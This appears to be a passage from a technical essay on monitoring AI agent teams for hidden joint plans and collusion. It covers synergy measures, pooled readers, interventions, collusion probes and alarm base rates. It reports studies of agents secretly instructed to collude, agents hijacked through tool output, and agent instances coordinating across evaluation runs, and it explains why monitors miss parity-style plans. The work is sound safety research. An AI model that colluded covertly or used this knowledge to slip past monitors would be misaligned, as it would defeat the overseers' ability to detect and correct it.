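The prompts should match in length and wording as closely as possible, and the tester should use the same records and number of runs as in the real test. A group of three with a three-agent parity plan would also show whether the test can find synergy beyond pairs.

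Positive controls matter most when the real test finds nothing, because a null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect. *PACE* makes this point about experiments on coordination. To find the smallest effect the test can detect, the tester can add noise to the parity bits, as Chu and Shen did, until the test no longer finds them. If the test misses them when they still contribute 0.2 bits, a null result can't rule out a plan that contributes 0.1 bits.

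Negative controls can leak information too. In the staffing problem from *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, each of four agents adjusts a shared starting estimate to account for one private fact. In one condition the agents exchange only numbers, but the difference between an agent's number and the starting estimate can reveal its fact, so this condition does not keep the agents' information separate.

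### Reading everything at once

A pooled reader is a model that receives the evidence of every agent in the group and answers a question about the plan. The tester then asks the same model the same question with each agent's evidence alone. If the pooled reader succeeds and all the single-agent readers fail, the group probably knows something that no member does.

This comparison requires no definition of redundancy and no training, and it works for synergy of any order. If the tester only marks whole answers right or wrong, it doesn't distinguish a split plan from a parity plan, but the tester can also ask about each part. Repeating the reading with a different agent left out each time can show whether the rest of the group could answer without that agent.

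A reader's success is stronger evidence than its failure, because a failure may only mean that too little effort went into the reading. As with decoders, the tester should therefore put at least as much effort into the single-agent readers as into the pooled one.

A misleading context can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose a single-agent reader puts 90% on the wrong one of two options, as an agent in a hidden-profile task might. The surprisal of the correct option is then log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, although the question contains only 1 bit. Comparing this with the pooled reader's result would give an impossible gain of more than 2 bits. The tester can avoid this by recording the single reader's answers across many cases and measuring how informative they are about the truth.

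Weak readers can reverse a result. In the three settings where Chu and Shen's agents jointly had 0.57 bits, perfect use of the evidence would have left 0.43 bits of uncertainty. When the smaller Qwen model was given all the evidence, its predictions had an average surprise of 0.66 to 0.78 bits. Its probability reports were also inaccurate, especially when the sensors were good. Together, these errors made the measured loss rise from 0.22 to 0.54 bits as the true loss fell from 0.57 to 0.11, so a tester who trusted this model would have ranked the three settings in reverse order.

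A pooled reader gives a lower limit on what the group knows. Babu and colleagues tested agents that had all the evidence but did not talk, and compared them with agents in a guided discussion. In the discussion, a program chose who spoke next and whether to ask for evidence, a clarification or a challenge. The best version of the guided discussion outperformed the agents that did not talk for 11 of 12 models. Qwen3-1.7B solved 27% of the tasks with all the evidence, but a guided group of the same model solved 64%. A tester who saw only the 27% figure might have concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

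A bigger limitation for a monitor is that the reader needs a specific question. HiddenBench lists the options, but a monitor watching a real group has no such list. It could ask whether the agents seem to be doing anything suspicious together, but a reader that tries enough combinations of facts will find some that look suspicious by coincidence. Trying many targets and reporting the highest synergy carries the same risk.

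The contexts may also be too long for a pooled reader. If 1,000 agents each have 100,000 tokens, it would have to read 100 million. Someone therefore has to shorten the material first, without knowing which details matter. Chu and Shen's lookup task gives an idea of how much this can reduce accuracy. One agent holds a manual with 16 or 64 entries, and another knows which entry the group needs. When a fixed rule filled a 64-token message from the manual without using the question, the message had room for seven entries and included the right one in only 29 of 100 cases. The reader, which could also guess, answered 74 correctly. When the agent with the manual learned the question first, the reader answered all 100 correctly. Summarising a parity plan could be harder still, since there may be nothing in either agent's context to mark its bit as important.

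Even with these limits, a pooled reader is useful for finding out why a group failed. In Chu and Shen's order-matching task, groups of the larger Qwen model gave 7 wrong answers out of 60 after discussion. In all seven cases, the agents had left out a fact they needed, and the same model answered correctly when given all the facts. The first speaker had a very tight word limit, which probably explains most of the omissions.

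### Changing what one agent knows

A pooled reader can establish that a group has joint information, but the group may never use it. To find out, a tester can change one agent's information and see whether the group acts differently. For the parcel delivery, the possible results look like this:

| What the group does | Change agent 1's information | Change agent 2's information | Change both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
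| Follows a parity plan | Gate changes | Gate changes | Gate stays the same |
| Follows a split plan | Gate changes | Time changes | Gate and time change |
| Follows agent 1 alone | Gate changes | No change | Gate changes |
| Ignores the information | No change | No change | No change |

Only the parity plan has the pattern in which either change moves the parcel to the other gate but both together leave it where it was. Because language models answer partly at random, the tester should repeat each of the four combinations of bits many times. Let Y_ab be the average result when agent 1 holds bit a and agent 2 holds bit b, with the north gate counted as +1 and the south gate as −1. The joint effect is then

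J = ¼ (Y₀₀ − Y₀₁ − Y₁₀ + Y₁₁)

J is 1 if the group always follows the parity plan, and 0 if it follows only one agent or ignores the bits. If the group follows the parity plan 80% of the time and does the opposite the other 20%, J is 0.6. J is an ordinary experimental statistic, and unlike PID it measures an effect that the tester caused.

The tester should usually replace an agent's information with another plausible value instead of deleting it, because a gap in the instructions may itself make the agent behave strangely. Changing one agent at a time can also miss some plans. If any two of three agents can recover a plan, deleting one agent's share will make no difference, so the tester has to try deleting two.

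A joint effect doesn't show that any agent has combined the information. The staircase light with two switches would give a J of 1 or −1, because the wiring combines the agents' actions. The tester can repeat the experiment with all messages blocked. If the effect disappears, the agents needed to communicate to produce it. If it remains, something outside their messages is combining the information.

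All of this requires control over the agents and the ability to rerun them. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) first defined collusion causally, so that a group colludes only if removing a communication would stop the harmful actions. They then dropped this condition because testers can't always run such counterfactuals, and required only that communication accompany harmful actions. They note that their own committee simulations would allow the causal test, which they plan to run.

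### Scoring agents with probes

Rose and colleagues looked for collusion in the agents' activations. They wrote 50 committee scenarios in which four agents discuss two options and vote. In the collusion runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to push the worse option. The researchers trained a linear probe to separate the colluders' activations from those of honest members, which gives each agent a score:

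s = z · d

Here z is the agent's activations on a standard scale, and d is the direction that best separates the two groups. They then tried five ways of getting one number for the whole committee. One takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest:

S = ½ (s₁ + s₂) − ½ (s₃ + s₄), with the scores in descending order

The first rule suits cases where one agent stands out, and the second suits cases with two colluders. Rose and colleagues show that both are standard likelihood-ratio tests if the scores are independent and Gaussian. No rule was best for every task and model, which fits their argument that the ideal rule depends on how many agents are colluding and how strongly collusion affects their scores.

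On new committee scenarios, the best rules had an AUROC of 1.00 for all four models. On a blackjack task in which two players secretly cooperate, which the probe was not trained on, the best rule for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Results were weaker on a set of six other tasks, such as code review and stock recommendations. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best AUROC on this set was 0.93, but at a 1% false alarm rate, the best rule detected only 38% of the collusion.

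Transfer was weaker still when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues used an environment in which two agents approve or reject each other's work but can't see enough of it to check it properly. They labelled 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. The best rule had an AUROC of 0.73, another had 0.64, and the other three were close to chance. They note that some of these agents may simply have shown poor judgment, so the labels are uncertain.

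### Instructions and decisions

In this training data, every colluder had a secret instruction and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents who received the same instruction and a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method did not separate these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46).

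Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among the honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and reran the model on the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61. On a code-review task and with two other models, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may have come from giving the probe inputs unlike its training data.

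Comparing episodes with the same prompt supports the same conclusion. Some agents were instructed to collude but never acted on it. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% when the agents did act and 5% when they had the refusal note. Its score therefore depended partly on what the agents did, but in large part on what they had been told.

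To isolate the decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts that let them choose whether to join the scheme, and 1,802 joined while 560 refused. Since both groups had the same instruction, a probe trained to separate them can't rely on it. The probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone, which suggests that the activations reflect the decision to some extent. It was still a weak monitor. The best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, and its worst errors were on agents who coordinated honestly in private.

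The probes also detected a goal that no prompt mentioned. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies, with the instructions removed, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on honest coordination. The probe trained with refusers had an AUROC of 0.995, and the one trained on free choices had 0.93. On only the messages from before the agents first argued for their option, in public or in private, the AUROCs fell to 0.97 and 0.67. They suggest that the probes mainly detect a collusive goal that the agent has not refused, but they can't rule out that the probes detect some other trace of the training replies.

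Erasing the probe's direction from the activations while the colluders wrote lowered their success rate from 41% to 26%, whereas the rate was 43% when a random direction was erased. The model seems to use whatever this direction represents when it colludes. However, adding the direction to refusers' activations was not enough to make them collude.

A PID test needs similar precautions. The instructions should stay the same while the plan varies, because otherwise a measure may respond to the instructions instead of the plan. The records should also end before the outcome appears in them. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Even trivial features (message length, message count, speaking position and committee size) together separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC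 of 0.88, though they separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.54, little better than guessing.

### What a probe can reveal about a parity plan

Suppose that in half of all runs, two agents hold the bits of a parity plan and know they are supposed to act on it together. In the other half, they do unrelated work. A tester could ask whether the agents are taking part in a plan, or which gate the plan specifies.

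| Target | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Both | Kind of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are the agents taking part? | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Which gate, in the runs with a plan? | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

Each agent knows that it is taking part, so a probe on either one could detect participation. But until the agents exchange messages, neither agent's activations alone reveal the gate. Combining the scores from participation probes on several agents can't recover it either, because a participating agent scores high whether its bit is 0 or 1.

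In a laboratory, the tester could train one probe to read agent 1's bit and another to read agent 2's, and check whether the two bits match. This works only because the tester already knows which bits matter and how they combine. Otherwise, the tester would need to train a decoder on both agents' activations and deal with the estimation problems that involves.

One of Rose and colleagues' five methods compares agents directly. It averages the cosine similarity between every pair of agents' activations, which involves summing the products of corresponding numbers. The right product can reveal a parity plan, so the method could in principle respond to one if the agents run on the same model and represent their bits in the same way. But the sum contains thousands of other products, which would probably hide the effect of that one.

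A participation probe will also miss joint knowledge that the agents don't know they have. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' split calculation, the two agents had no shared intention for a probe to detect, but a pooled reader with both contexts could have found the answer just by multiplying 39 by 34.

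## What an alarm would show in a running deployment

A company that runs thousands of agent teams might want an alarm that goes off whenever a team's synergy is high. Even if synergy could be estimated perfectly, the alarm's usefulness would depend on how closely synergy tracks what the company is worried about.

### The case for synergy as a criterion

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas make the broadest argument for applying PID to AI. They object that AI researchers use "synergy" for several different things, such as interactions between attention heads or a team's advantage over its members, so nobody can compare the claims or properly dispute them. Under their criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

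This makes a claim of emergence falsifiable, because zero synergy would refute it, but only after the researcher has chosen the parts, the target, the timescale and the measure. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't supply these. In the split plan, for example, changing the target can raise the synergy from zero to one bit.

They also think that PID is a useful vocabulary even where nobody can compute it. One of their examples is a study in which people answered questions better with an AI model than alone, even when the AI couldn't solve the questions by itself. Riedl and Rosas reason that the AI had almost no information of its own about those answers, and that redundancy must be small on questions the person also finds hard, so most of the gain must be synergy. This helps organise the evidence, but an AI that gets a question wrong can still be informative, for example by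 explaining a concept the person needs.

Some critics prefer mutual information or O-information to PID because they are easier to compute. Riedl and Rosas reply that researchers should keep using these simpler measures, and that PID shows what they mix together. Other critics point out that hypergraphs and causal models already describe interactions among many parts. Riedl and Rosas answer that neither separates redundant from synergistic information about a target. They also accept that attention heads, groups of agents and human–AI pairs work by very different mechanisms, but they expect comparing them to yield testable predictions.

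These replies are reasonable, but they mostly defend PID as a set of concepts. Monitoring requires a reliable number for one particular group.

### Grades of evidence

Riedl and Rosas grade claims about synergy from detection up to prediction. The table lists their evidence from the guessing game and what the equivalent would be for a joint plan.

| Grade | Evidence from the guessing game | Equivalent for a joint plan |
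| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Scores above those of shuffled logs | The agents' records together reveal the plan, and no single agent's context does |
| Localisation | Synergy in pairs rather than triplets | The tester knows which agents hold the pieces |
| Causal identification | Randomly assigned prompts changed the scores | Changing one agent's piece changes what the group does |
| Control | The theory-of-mind prompt steered the groups | Replacing or blocking a piece stops the plan |
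| Prediction | An untested conjecture about prompts and attention heads | The tester can forecast which new groups will form such a plan |

An alarm from a synergy test provides only the lowest grade of evidence. The higher grades also need careful reading. For example, Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the experiment can show that prompts affect synergy, but not that synergy affects success, because nobody varied the synergy itself.

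### Whether the argument covers joint knowledge

Riedl and Rosas come closest to discussing joint knowledge in a passage about a person who knows something but expresses it only when an AI prompts them. They count this information as synergistic because it doesn't appear in the person's answers alone. But the person knew it all along, so the synergy comes from recording what they said instead of what they knew. Recording agents' messages instead of their contexts creates the same problem.

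Their criterion is also necessary but not sufficient for emergence, although they treat positive scores in the guessing game as confirming emergence. For joint plans, synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient, as the examples of the split plan and the two unrelated coins show.

### Why synergy is not a sign of danger

An example in the appendix to Riedl and Rosas's paper has the same form as a common safety rule. Two agents each approve a payment half the time, independently, and the payment goes through only if both approve. The amounts of information are the same as for the question of whether the parcel goes to the north gate at night, where BROJA gives 0.5 bits of synergy. The appendix instead defines synergy as the most information about the outcome that could be disclosed without revealing anything about either vote. The best choice is to disclose whether the votes match. If they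 differ, the payment has failed, and if they match, it is equally likely to have failed or gone through. This gives 0.31 bits of information about the outcome. A company that introduced this rule to make its agents safer would therefore raise their synergy.

Ordinary division of labour can also produce synergy. If one agent writes the code that sends data and another writes the code that receives it, the program works only if both use the same format. When each agent picks one of two formats at random, their choices together carry one bit of synergy about whether the program works. Complementary roles, or contributions that add up, can also produce synergy about a group's result.

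Harmful groups, on the other hand, may have very little synergy. If each subagent in the espionage campaign that Anderson describes knew its own subtask in full, the BROJA synergy about the list of subtasks would be zero. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used exploits that other agents had posted on their message board, which made that information redundant. Anderson also warns that something in a shared environment could make many agents misbehave in the same way at once, which would also show up as redundancy.

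| | Harmless groups | Harmful groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High synergy | Two agents must both approve a payment; two pieces of code must match; unconnected agents repeat themselves, under I_min or MMI | A parity plan; a split plan, if the target is whether it gets past a guard |
| Low synergy | All agents share a briefing; agents work on unrelated tasks | Every agent knows the plan; an orchestrator knows it; each agent knows its own step; the plan never varies |

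### How many alarms would be correct

Suppose one group in 1,000 has a harmful joint plan, and the test detects 80% of these groups but raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. Among 100,000 groups, 100 have a harmful plan, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless groups. Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms, or about 1.6%, are correct.

In general, if π is the share of groups that are harmful, T is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, then

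share of alarms that are correct = πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of a harmful plan sixteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.6%. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.02%. But a reviewer would have to investigate about 63 alarms for every harmful plan found.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more plans. The table shows the trade-off for 100,000 groups, assuming the scores of harmful and harmless groups follow bell curves of equal width.

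| False alarm rate | Harmful groups detected, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 100 | 21% |

This hypothetical test has an AUROC of about 0.96, which is generous. Riedl's group test flagged only about 3.5% of individual groups.

Detectors for single agents already have this problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors for agents hijacked by instructions hidden in tool output. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879 and caught 77% of the hijacked sessions. Only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct if 2% of sessions were hijacked, and only 0.4% if 0.1% were. Test sets with many positive cases hide how common false alarms would be. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection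 and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of a detector's flags were correct, but 87% of the runs in the test were failures. The paper acknowledges that no real deployment fails that often and that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on what the harmless cases are like. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of the alerts from Abbasi and colleagues' detector would be correct if all the other sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. For a synergy test, the hard negatives are harmless teams that work closely together. If a fifth of harmless groups had as much synergy as the harmful ones, the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to 20%, and only 0.4% of alarms would be correct. In Riedl's guessing game, the pair test flagged 32% of groups, though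 none had a harmful plan. At that false alarm rate, 0.25% of alarms would be correct.

Repeating the test can rule out a chance result, but a harmless team with a two-person approval rule could trigger the alarm every time. A follow-up test that looks for harm instead of synergy is more useful. If a pooled reader also caught 80% of harmful plans and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless groups, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 20% of the groups flagged by both would have a harmful plan.

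People reviewing the alarms may not keep up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), warns that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until their checks become reflexive. It suggests adding known failures to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

### Searching for the agents involved

The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single comparison, but 100 agents can form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triplets and more than 75 million groups of five. If no pair or triplet has any synergy, about 248 pairs and 8,085 triplets will still pass a 5% threshold by chance.

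The false positives may also cluster. Each agent belongs to 99 pairs, so one agent with an unusual habit could appear in dozens of flagged pairs and be mistaken for a ringleader.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 4,950 pairs, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.00001. *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) notes that the correction tends to be too strict when the tests are not independent, which makes real effects harder to detect. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a test that detects 80% of real cases at the 5% threshold would detect only about 4% at the corrected one. Restoring the 80% detection rate would take roughly four times as many observations.

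The tester would also need far more surrogate data, because 1,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value below about 0.001. *Identification of redundant and synergetic circuits in triplets of electrophysiological data* (2014) used 50,000 shuffles with a Bonferroni correction, which is enough for about 2,500 comparisons, or every pair in a group of 71. Testing every pair in a group of 100 would take about 99,000 shuffles. If the tester made the surrogates by time-shifting a single log, that log would have to cover about 99,000 rounds.

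*Multiplex Hypergraph Modeling of Higher Order Structures in Psychometric Networks* (2026) looks for related sets of three to five items in a psychological questionnaire. It uses the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the sets it selects. The paper also discards very small effects and any set that adds nothing to its smaller subsets. These are good precautions for agents too, but if only one pair out of 4,950 has a plan, Benjamini–Hochberg is hardly more lenient than Bonferroni.

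Making fewer comparisons helps more. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) considers only triplets in which every pair is connected, ranks them by synergy and selects the top ones. This method requires an estimate of the number of real three-way interactions. Whoever monitors the agents may know which of them can message each other, but won't know how many plans to expect.

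### What a deployment must supply

Using a synergy test in a deployment requires a target, repeated comparable runs, knowledge of which agents belong together, synchronised logs, and access to the records of every company involved.

The target must vary and be something the monitor can observe, such as whether a payment goes through. If the monitor chooses the target after seeing the logs, that choice adds another source of multiple comparisons.

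Comparable runs are hard to get because deployments keep changing. Reid and colleagues note that agents adapt to one another, that the links between them may change, and that the same starting state can lead to different outcomes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that a detector's AUROC fell when the agent's sampling settings changed, and stayed lower until the researchers updated the set of trusted runs used for comparison. Testers should therefore be wary of pooling runs from before and after a model update.

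The runs also have to be separate. Anderson reports that during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs. Runs linked this way are not independent observations, and a tester who treats each run as a complete group will leave out some of the group's members.

Even counting the agents can be difficult. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. If one agent posted half of a message from each of two accounts, the accounts would appear under PID to hold a plan jointly, although a single agent knew all of it.

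*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) gives a method for finding which agents belong together. It measures the mutual information between every pair of agents' activations, treats the results as a network, and divides the network where the links are weakest. The method recovered programmed coalitions among small agents trained by reinforcement learning. But a shared prompt can also link agents, and a parity plan creates no link because its bits are independent. The method is therefore better for narrowing a search than for ruling agents out.

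The agents' logs need a common clock because measuring synergy depends on matching the right records. If two agents draw new parity bits every round and one log is a round behind, the records will show no synergy about the plan. A clock error has the same effect as a time shift in surrogate data.

When the agents belong to different companies, each company may hold only half of the evidence. Reid and colleagues describe a trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Sharing patterns wouldn't reveal a parity plan if each company searched its own data separately, because neither half of the evidence contains a pattern. For joint investigations, Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities for agents, a log that reveals tampering, and records signed by each company. A signature shows that the company stands by its record, but the record could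 still be false. The infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of agents on the open internet with information-theoretic measures does not yet exist.

### Offline audits and live monitoring

An audit can meet most of these requirements by running the same task many times in a controlled environment, but live monitoring of a single run can meet few of them.

| Requirement | Offline audit | Live monitoring of one run |
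| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | The tester chooses or plants it | The plan is unknown, and the outcome may come too late |
| Comparable runs | Hundreds, with the same models and roles | One, during which behaviour may change |
| Membership | The tester assembles the group | Agents may join, leave or use several accounts |
| Logs | One clock and complete contexts | Possible gaps and mismatched clocks |
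| Access across companies | Possible in a shared test environment | Usually limited to a company's own agents |

The most basic difference is that a running deployment is a single run, which contains only one plan. A live monitor can still measure how the agents' actions predict their next ones, but it can't rule out habits or shared feedback as the explanation.

An auditor with 500 runs of a payment task could vary what each agent knows, measure the agents' joint information about whether the payment goes through, and check the result by changing one agent's information. The auditor could also create surrogates by pairing one agent's records from one run with another agent's records from a different run, which avoids the problem of having too few time shifts.

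Audit results apply only to the conditions tested. Reid and colleagues warn that another company's agent may behave well in a test but differently in deployment, where its incentives have changed. Thresholds may not hold in new conditions either. When Abbasi and colleagues tested one detector on types of work it had not been trained on, with entirely new tools, its false alarm rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. Before relying on a threshold, an auditor should therefore check it on ordinary activity from the deployment.

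A synergy test is probably most useful for guiding other monitoring. If an audit finds that two agents' records reveal much more together than separately, the company can have a pooled reader examine both agents' contexts together during live runs.

### Reporting checklist

Riedl and Rosas provide a fourteen-item checklist for synergy claims and recommend that researchers report any item they can't answer instead of omitting it. The list below adapts their checklist to joint plans and adds items on knowledge, harm and alarms.

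1. The claim: whether the group holds information jointly, acts on it or has a harmful plan, and which grade of evidence supports this.
2. The agents: which ones the test included, whether it left out an orchestrator or a person, and how the tester knew that different accounts belonged to different agents.
3. The records: whether they are contexts, messages, actions or activations, and when they end.
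4. The target: why and when the tester chose it, and how many others the tester tried.
5. The information: how much each agent has, how much they have together, and the range for synergy, followed by the value under a named measure.
6. The order of synergy: the largest combination of agents that the test could detect.
7. The data: the number of independent runs, the categories, the time lag and the correction for bias.
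8. The surrogates: what they preserve, what they destroy and how many the tester used.
9. The comparisons: how many pairs or larger groups the tester examined, and how the tester corrected for this.
10. The controls: the results for a parity plan, a split plan, a plan that every agent knows and unrelated records, and the smallest joint effect the test could find.
11. The interventions: what happened when the tester changed one agent's information, then another's, then both.
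12. The alarms: the detection rate, the false alarm rates for ordinary and closely coordinated harmless groups, the assumed share of harmful groups, and the share of alarms that would be correct.
13. The materials: the model versions, prompts, code and random seeds.
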